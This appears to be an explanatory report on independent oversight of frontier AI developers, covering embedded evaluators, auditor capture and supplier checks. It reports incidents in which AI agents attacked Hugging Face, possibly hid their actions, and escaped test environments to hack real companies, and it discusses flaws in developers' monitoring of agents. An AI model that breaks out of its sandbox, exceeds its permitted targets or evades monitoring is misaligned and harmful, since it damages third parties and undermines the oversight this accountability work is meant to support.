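Unlike in the other three arrangements, the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face already knew that something had gone wrong. They knew which week and which agents to examine, and had to reconstruct what the agents did and why.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether the agents hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last question. METR had already proposed versions of the other six in a general plan for such investigations.

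The investigation's scope left out several questions from that plan, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also did not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and, according to ITPro, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The investigation cannot settle that allegation because it covered only one incident.

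OpenAI originally invited the investigators for two days. It asked them back twice, once to clarify how it had put the data together and once to give them a fuller set. The extra time changed the report substantially. Until the third visit, for example, the investigators thought a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. It was usually the name of one of the leading agents, and a report based only on the first two days would have included the mistake.

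The investigators also had too much material to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents search and summarise them, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could but relied on the agents for much of the rest, and they expect that some errors remain. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of that model had used the message board during the incident. METR acknowledges that the analysis agents' biases may have influenced its impressions.

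Despite these limits, the inquiry established a great deal about what had happened, in part because OpenAI kept agreeing to requests for more data. It could not show how many similar incidents had gone unnoticed, because this kind of inquiry starts only after someone has found a problem.

### What have evaluators found so far?

Evaluators have found weaknesses at both companies. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

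The pilot at OpenAI produced a similar result. METR and Redwood found several flaws in the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their summary in October. Readers can be confident that the flaws existed, because outsiders found them, but they have only OpenAI's word for the fixes. A short second visit could test the fixes and check that they had not opened new gaps.

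Evaluators have also criticised a company's reasoning. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI systems that automate research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The review showed that an evaluator with access to a company was willing to publish an unfavourable judgement of it, although it did not show that Anthropic's conclusion was false.

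METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, in October and November. Apollo's assessment is too recent to have produced results.

Estimating how many flaws remain is harder. Two teams could do it by searching the same system separately and comparing lists. If one team finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, with four on both lists, then the second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If its eight flaws are also 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the flaws that are easiest to find.

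### Can six people cover a large developer?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in comments that Global Security Mag collected after Anthropic's announcement. He expects a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents, and to miss problems in whatever it doesn't get to. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. He still prefers having the six-person team to having none.

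Others in the same collection were more enthusiastic. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security thought evaluators are more likely to find what a company overlooked if they can see how it reached its answers. These are good reasons to embed evaluators, but they do not answer Krell's point about numbers.

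Six evaluators do not need to read every transcript to detect common violations. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts a year. If each evaluator reads 20 a day for 220 days, together they will read 26,400, or 2.6% of the total. If only one transcript contains a serious violation, they will almost certainly miss it. But if 1% of transcripts contain a violation that they would recognise, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

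So a small team can check a company's normal practices quite well, such as whether staff usually follow up a monitor's alerts, but it cannot show that something rare, such as a single attempt at subversion, never happened. The team also needs to draw its own sample from the complete set of records, because the calculation no longer applies if the developer picks the 300 transcripts.

Krell is right that six people cannot audit the whole company. AI tools let a small team search far more material, though the incident inquiry shows how hard it is to check the tools' work. Specialists can also take on parts of the job, as SecureBio has begun to do at Anthropic. Krell suggests judging Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable, which outsiders could easily check if the company published the number of evaluators each year.

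### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

The criticism of OpenAI's terms is stronger. On 12 September Altman pledged to match Anthropic by giving embedded evaluators employee-like access, meaning access to tools, documents and people close to what the company's own risk staff have. OpenAI comes closest to this on tools. Its assessors can receive source code, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

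Evaluators have much less access to a company's staff than ordinary employees do. Von Arx believes only two of the four organisations can talk to employees, and she says none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An ordinary employee can ask a colleague in another team what went wrong last week, but Apollo's staff can do so only if OpenAI has approved that colleague. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly.

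OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also cited the lack of standards for embedded evaluations, but this is a weak defence because Altman had already set a standard by comparing evaluators with employees.

A better argument for limiting access, which OpenAI did not make in that reply, is that an evaluator with wide access could leak trade secrets, deliberately or by accident. Reuters reports that AI companies worry about staff taking information to rivals. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably want to see an evaluator's defences before giving it full access. Narrow access may also be enough for a narrow question. METR can probably judge misbehaviour in one training run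 without reading messages about the rest of the business, and it can set its own priorities within that run.

These are reasons to start small, but the current programme is still not the one Altman described. Anthropic had given METR something much closer to it a month earlier, so the pledge was possible to keep. OpenAI calls the November agreements a first phase, and Apollo describes its pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader access. OpenAI could still keep the pledge by letting at least one team read internal messages and speak privately to any willing employee.

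## Can an evaluator that the company chooses be trusted?

Wider access would not help much if evaluators had a reason to go easy on the company that let them in. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how strong this incentive can be among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Plants that disclosed what they paid had spent an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

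The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half at random and changed four things for them:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
3. Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
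4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the technicians'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements at the same plants showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that to about 5%.

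Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones. So the old system's problem was mostly the incentives it gave auditors, and replacing dishonest firms with honest ones would probably not have fixed it for long.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the excess was small. Honest audits made plants cleaner only where the regulator was likely to punish a bad result.

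### Would the same changes work for AI?

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, for example, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. Two years may also be too short to see whether auditors and technicians would eventually collude.

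AI has a smaller and more specialised pool of evaluators than pollution control does. In Gujarat, 34 to 42 audit firms did one standard job, and more of them volunteered than the researchers could use. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. They also specialise, so a group that tests for biological risks cannot replace one that studies scheming.

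Changing auditors was easy in Gujarat because each visit took about a day. An evaluator may need weeks to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

Repeat checks may be the hardest part to copy. Technicians can measure smoke from the same chimney and compare numbers, but two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model would subvert its developers because there is no agreed way to measure this. A bonus for matching a second evaluator's conclusion might then only reward evaluators for thinking alike.

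### How auditors become dependent

An auditor is captured when it comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. This can happen without a bribe. A company that can choose its auditor will tend to avoid strict ones, so auditors who want work have a reason to be known as lenient. Being paid by the company strengthens this incentive, especially if the auditor also sells it other services worth more than the audit.

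Repeat business can make leniency profitable even for an evaluator that values its reputation. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. An unfavourable report makes the evaluator 30 percentage points more likely to lose the contract, so honesty costs it $1.5 million on average. A falsely favourable report has a 10% chance of being discovered, which would cost the evaluator $10 million in other work, or $1 million on average. The evaluator therefore expects to lose less money by being lenient, even though exposure would cost it twice as much as losing the client.

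The company also controls access. It can give a friendly evaluator more time and better data, and give a difficult one only what the contract requires. Finally, the people doing the audit may hope to work for the company, which can make them reluctant to embarrass it even if their employer has nothing to lose.

Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron is an example of all of this. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and in 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. Early in 2001, its partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. When an accounting expert at Andersen objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee.

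Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, conclude that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, looked the other way to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Andersen lost its business within a year of Enron's collapse in December 2001, so fear for its reputation should have been a powerful deterrent. But the partners who handled Enron depended on that one account, while the whole firm shared the risk of exposure.

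Congress responded by restricting the other services auditors could sell to their clients and creating a body to oversee auditors. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, though three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of doing so. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

**The PIP scandal** shows that a company can also get a clean report by deceiving its auditor. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. European law let it choose the private body that certified its quality controls, and it chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV's inspectors announced their visits in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the evidence. By the time French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

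In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. They had to look further only if they had evidence that something might be wrong. A certifier that did more would have been more expensive and intrusive than its competitors, and manufacturers were free to choose a competitor instead.

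### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators?

AI developers chose all the evaluators now working inside their companies. METR comes closest to financial independence. It relies on donations and, as NPR reports, says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. That rule would exclude a fee for the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. But METR accepts free use of the companies' models, and it acknowledges that this and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

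METR shares an office building with staff from AI companies, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power, thinks some overlap is unavoidable because people with the right expertise will have met during their careers.

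Other evaluators have clearer commercial interests. In September 2026, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators, from the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. Andersen's consulting work for Enron created a similar problem. There is no evidence that Accenture has softened any finding.

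Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more unusual because an OpenAI executive had proposed buying it that summer for more than $5 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays reporting by The Information. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February. The talks failed, partly because Goodfire's managers thought that selling its technology to several developers might be worth more in the long run. Anthropic had also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates has a reason to please that company, but Goodfire's plan to serve several developers also gives it a reason to be impartial, because they would all need to trust it.

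A developer can put pressure on an evaluator with short deadlines as well as money. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio disclosed all this and tested less than it would have liked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator that refuses a rushed test may not get to test the model at all, and the developer can ask somebody else.

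The conditions that AI Evaluator Forum published in September address several of these problems. Besides the rules on ownership, outside business and payment described earlier, developers would have to:

- bring in several evaluation organisations and let them disclose where they disagree
- let evaluators speak to the company's board without going through its managers
- give them access equivalent to that of senior staff who assess similar risks
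- protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits, and make sure that an unflattering report does not end their funding

Accenture would probably fail the rule against other significant business with the developer. METR would pass the rules on money, provided that free use of models does not count as a reward that depends on its findings. But the conditions do not stop a developer from choosing its evaluators or from declining to invite a strict one back. The promise of continued funding would limit the harm to an evaluator that was not invited back only if the money came from somebody other than the developer.

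The signatories include staff from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, who would benefit if developers had to hire more evaluators. They are also best placed to see what goes wrong, and most of the conditions would make it harder for them to give a developer a favorable report in return for more work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator's independence also depends on whether employees feel safe talking to it. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

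In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. He says nobody specified what he had said or when, or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

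Balesni gave a similar account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they worked closely with outsiders.

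OpenAI denies this. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also claims to have found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private.

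Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he accepts that the company could have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself. Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a rule about information and also be an inconvenient critic.

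The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI has not done so, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This seems the more important request, because an employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it, and the safest course is to tell evaluators less. The Forum's condition on retaliation protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them.

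### Who else could choose the evaluator?

Each of the main proposals deals with part of the problem.

| Remedy | Conflict it removes | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The evaluator depends on one developer for its fee | Developers together may still control the fund |
| Assignment by a neutral body | The developer shops for a lenient evaluator | The evaluator needs the developer's cooperation, and its staff may want jobs there |
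| Several evaluators at once | One evaluator can bury a problem by itself | The developer can drop the strictest |
| State licensing | A dishonest evaluator risks only its reputation | Licensed evaluators still compete for the developer's business |
| Industry standards body | Each developer picks its own tester | Developers can jointly press for weak standards |

**Pooled funding.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund that would both select and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and move evaluators to a different company after a set period.

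The main weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. If the fund's evaluators embarrassed two of its largest contributors in the same year, both could leave. A legal duty to pay would prevent this and stop companies from staying out while others paid.

**Assignment by a neutral body** comes closest to what the researchers did in Gujarat, but it needs enough evaluators to choose from. Suppose four organisations can run a particular test. If conflict rules exclude one that sells the developer other services and two whose staff recently worked there, only one is left, and the developer can predict who will get the job. One answer is to relax the rules on past employment but keep the rule on current business, because current business probably creates the stronger incentive. The rules could also cover where evaluators' staff work next. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*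 lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. Cool-off periods usually require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it evaluated.

**Several evaluators at once.** A second evaluator makes it more likely that someone will expose a false report. In the example above, raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 20% doubled the expected loss from leniency to $2 million, which is more than the $1.5 million that honesty cost. This works only if both evaluators examine the same question. OpenAI has four assessors but gave them mostly different jobs, so if one plays down a problem, the others may never see it.

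SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies that could certify AI developers. AB 1405, introduced there the same year, would require certain AI auditors to register with the state and would let the public report their misconduct.

Gujarat's experience suggests that neither would be enough alone. Its auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for a false report. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. They still falsified more than a quarter of their readings, because plants chose them and the regulator rarely checked their work. The original version of SB 813 might even have increased the temptation to shop around, because it made a certificate more valuable by giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits.

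**An industry standards body.** In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test frontier models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing such a body before the alarm of that September.

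A shared body would be harder for one company to capture, and it could afford specialists that a small evaluator could not. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, the US brokerage industry's shared regulator, and a government agency oversees its rules. An agreement between developers would lack both safeguards, so a developer that failed a test could resign.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants clear standards for measurement, a way to report failed tests to the right people outside the company, and a duty to fix what testers find. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require developers to embed evaluators. Such a law would give evaluators more bargaining power, since developers could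 no longer refuse to have them. But the conflict of interest would remain if developers still chose their own evaluators.

These schemes can be combined. A fund that also assigned evaluators would cover two of the four changes made in Gujarat, and it could add repeat checks for the parts of an evaluation that have a definite answer. Repeat checks are in one respect easier for AI than for pollution, because a saved version of a model does not change between visits, whereas the smoke from a chimney does. If an evaluator falsified five results and a second team reran a random 20% of the tests, there would be about a 67% chance that the second team would recheck at least one of the five (1 − 0.8⁵).

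## How can suppliers and contractors be checked?

Developers outsource some of their safety work to other companies, where evaluators in the developer's own offices cannot see it. Suppose a developer promises that its unreleased models will not break into other people's computers. A testing firm must then isolate the machines where it tests a model, a cloud company must secure the copies it stores, early customers must keep to the uses they agreed to, and the chips must work as their maker claims. The developer is responsible for the whole promise but controls only part of the work, and some of its suppliers have suppliers of their own.

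### Who was responsible for the Irregular incidents?

In 2026, a problem at the testing firm Irregular affected four developers. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the firm in 2023, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. It tests models for security risks before release. That spring, it had models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google try to break into the systems of fictional companies. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they did, and some entered the systems of real companies.

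Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of who controlled each safeguard. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations.

| Safeguard | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing the test environment | Irregular, though Anthropic could have checked | Neither checked carefully enough to find the open connection |
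| Instructions to the model | Anthropic | They wrongly told the model it had no internet access, and set no limits on where to look |
| Name of the fictional target | Irregular | In one test, a real website had the same name |
| Watching the tests | Both | Neither noticed for up to three months |
| Blocking the model from hacking | Anthropic | Off on purpose, to measure what the model could do |

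Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A Meta spokesperson told CNN's Gold that the cause was "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular said this was the same issue that Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic's approach is more useful because a developer can check that the connection is closed before it provides a model with its safeguards off. When two companies could both do a check, each may assume the other has done it, so their contract should name the one responsible.

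None of these companies is known to have noticed the break-ins as they happened. They came to light only because of a different incident:

- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.
- **23 July:** Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar, and found all three incidents by the next day.
- **27 July:** Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations. The two it could reach had not detected anything.
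- **29 July:** Irregular told OpenAI that its models were involved too.
- **30 July:** Anthropic told the public.
- **4 August:** OpenAI did the same.
- **5 August:** Meta confirmed its case, hours after The Information published Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.
- **18 September:** Google confirmed its case to The Wall Street Journal.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had gone wrong. Before that, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. A 95% chance would have required a random sample of about 39% of the runs.

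Even a complete search covers only the records that go into it. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could rule out further incidents. The question about further incidents was fair, since ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says Anthropic later reported a fourth.

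### Who tells the public?

Each developer decided for itself whether to disclose. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google told the three companies its Gemini model had broken into, but saw no need for a public announcement because the break-ins had done no harm. Google also said that the model stopped once it identified the systems as real.

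This may be a reasonable way to decide whether the public needs a warning about Gemini, but it leaves out what the incident showed about Irregular. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence of what the models can do, while one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem. Outsiders could not tell which had happened until somebody connected the announcements.

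Irregular could have connected them in August, when it published *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Irregular now says it told every affected developer in late July, but Google had not yet commented, so readers could easily have concluded that only three developers were involved.

Irregular also wrote in its post that the disclosures concerned one underlying issue and were not materially separate incidents, though Anthropic had described three, each in a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. He also said that the post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and contained nothing an outside reader could prove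 false.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, handled a similar problem better that summer. It had deliberately given models internet access for a test that began on 25 July, and some of them went beyond their permitted targets. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute found this activity through its security monitoring on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. According to The Record, the institute reported which models were involved, how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and promised an independent review. However, it did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

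Irregular's job was harder in one respect, because it usually gets 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations and the problem appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced ones. Developers set or at least accept those deadlines, so they share responsibility for what a supplier misses because of them. Irregular has since promised more manual review and clearer agreements with customers about how each test works. It also wants companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts, which would remove one reason for delay after an incident.

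### Contract workers

Developers also hire many people, through other companies, to rate and correct their models' answers. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against helping with biological weapons had not worked on the platforms these people used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access during that time.

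Anthropic left the vetting of contract workers to the outside vendors that employed them, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers whom Anthropic worries about. Either safeguard could have partly made up for weakness in the other. But Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models did not cover these platforms, so Anthropic did not know how much it was relying on the vendors. It has since raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

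Anthropic then used one of its models to search for harmful conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The small sample matters because Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. If ten of the 378 transcripts had come from such an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 43% chance of missing them all. Reading all 378 would not have taken long. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, partly because most conversations were short, but says the discovery makes it more likely that it has similar undiscovered problems.

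That April, a tip from outside the company also revealed that a few contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. In this case, outside reporting worked better than the vendors' own checks.

### Self-attestation

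The cheapest way for a developer to check a supplier is to send it a questionnaire or a list of rules and have someone there sign a statement that the supplier complies.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new testing rules. Firms should keep tests off the internet by default and verify this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the model can complete the task, tell it what it must not touch, and use a live monitor that stops any run that goes out of bounds. The rules are specific enough to check, but the published version gives Anthropic no right to inspect a firm's logs and sets no penalty for skipping a step.

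The US Defense Department (DoD) has much longer experience with such promises. Many of its contractors hold information that is sensitive but not classified, and the standard NIST SP 800-171 lists 110 security requirements for protecting it. Before winning a contract, a company must attest that it complies or will comply. The attestation is weakened by the words "will comply", because a company can truthfully sign it when a required safeguard is only planned.

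The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) compared some of these promises with the contractors' computer systems. It started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million, but only nine were suitable for the audit. All nine had deficiencies. The inspectors did not choose them at random. A random sample with the same result would suggest that at least about 70% of all the contractors had deficiencies (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05), but this sample can't support that estimate with the same confidence.

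The audit also found that officials had not verified contractors' security before awarding contracts. The officials did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information, so they could not have listed every company that needed checking.

*Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarises five audits in which inspectors examined 29 contractors. All five found that officials had no process for verifying that contractors complied with the requirements the inspectors examined. Four found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or a second proof of identity at login, which are basic protections that an official could have checked in an afternoon. Of the inspectors' 116 recommendations, 24 were still open, some after four years.

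Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies to the government about its security may have to pay three times the government's losses, plus up to $27,018 per false claim. Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf, so an employee who knows a statement is false can bring a case without waiting for an inspection. A developer's private contract with a testing firm would need its own penalties and whistleblower channel.

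### Certification

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in response to weak attestations. The programme requires contractors that handle more important information to pass an assessment by an approved outside organisation, while others can still assess themselves.

The CMMC programme has moved slowly. Inspectors recommended in 2019 that officials check contractors' security before awarding contracts and at least once a year afterwards. A 2020 rule required some verification, but the DoD Office of Inspector General noted that it covered only contracts awarded or extended after November 2020. CMMC requirements began to appear in new contracts in November 2025, mostly as self-assessments. The phase that makes outside certification a normal condition of many contracts was due to begin on 10 November 2026, and the department does not plan to apply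 the programme in full until November 2028.

Certifiers also need to be checked. A 2025 audit found that the US Department of Defense had authorised assessment organisations without properly ensuring that they met all the eligibility rules, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*. The department therefore had less reason to trust their certificates than it seemed, although the finding does not show that their assessments were poor.

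A similar certificate for AI testing firms would probably not have prevented the Irregular incidents. An assessor might have confirmed that Irregular had a procedure for sealing its test environments and followed it on the day of the visit. But the failure occurred in particular environments, which Irregular might have set up later or the assessor might have had no reason to open. Certification is better suited to things that change slowly, such as how a firm vets its staff, stores passwords and keeps logs. It also saves four developers from each sending the same firm a questionnaire.

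### Contract audit rights

A developer can instead use a contract that lets it inspect the supplier's records and systems. MeriTalk reported that Defense Department inspectors found weaknesses at ten contractors and then suggested that the department's offices include right-to-audit clauses.

Such a right is useful only if somebody uses it. Anthropic already had the transcripts in which its models attacked real companies, and could have found the problem months earlier without asking Irregular for anything. A good clause would therefore set how often the developer checks the records, as well as which records it may see. It would also cover the supplier's network logs, because these show which connections a test made even if nobody recognises the importance of the transcript.

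Audit rights are harder to grant when rivals share a supplier. Irregular worked for four competing developers, and if it let Anthropic's auditors inspect all its systems, they might learn about an unreleased Google model. Its customers could avoid this by jointly paying for one auditor, who would examine the shared systems and tell all of them about any fault. If an auditor had done this in May, Google and Meta would not have had to wait for Anthropic's discovery in July.

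Audit rights also tend to stop at the first supplier. If a testing firm rents computers from a cloud company, the developer has no contract with that company and may not know which one it is. The developer can require the testing firm to impose the same terms on its own suppliers, but a small firm lacks the bargaining power to demand an inspection of a large cloud company's data centres and will usually have to accept the cloud company's own certificates.

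### Unannounced tests

The most direct check is to test a supplier without its knowledge. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with companies that make DNA to order. Many of these companies say they screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. With the FBI's approval, the researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 companies, and in 2024 they reported that 36 had shipped them.

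Industry representatives objected that the buyers were legitimate researchers. If a company confirmed this before shipping, its checks may have worked. But a company that never asked would also have shipped, so such a test should record what the supplier asked as well as whether it sent the goods. Even with this limitation, outsiders learned far more from the result than they would have from 38 statements of good practice.

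Under a 2024 US federal framework, researchers with government funding were to buy DNA only from companies that attest to screening their orders and customers, so it again relied on the companies' word. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework and asked for verifiable screening.

AI developers could use the same method on their suppliers if the contract allows it. For example, a developer could send a testing firm a harmless program in place of a model and have it try to contact a web address the developer owns. If the message arrived, the environment was not sealed. If the firm then failed to report the message, its monitoring was not working either. The developer could also have someone apply for a contract job under an agreed false identity, to see whether the vendor's vetting caught them.

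Surprise tests can miss a fault that affects only part of a supplier's work. Internet access was open in only some of Irregular's test environments, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). If it had been open in one in ten environments, one test of a random environment would have had a 10% chance of finding the fault, and a developer would have needed 22 tests for a 90% chance. Checking the connection automatically before every run would be more reliable. Surprise tests are better for finding out whether the supplier runs that check and responds when it fails.

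### Who watches a model sold through another company's cloud?

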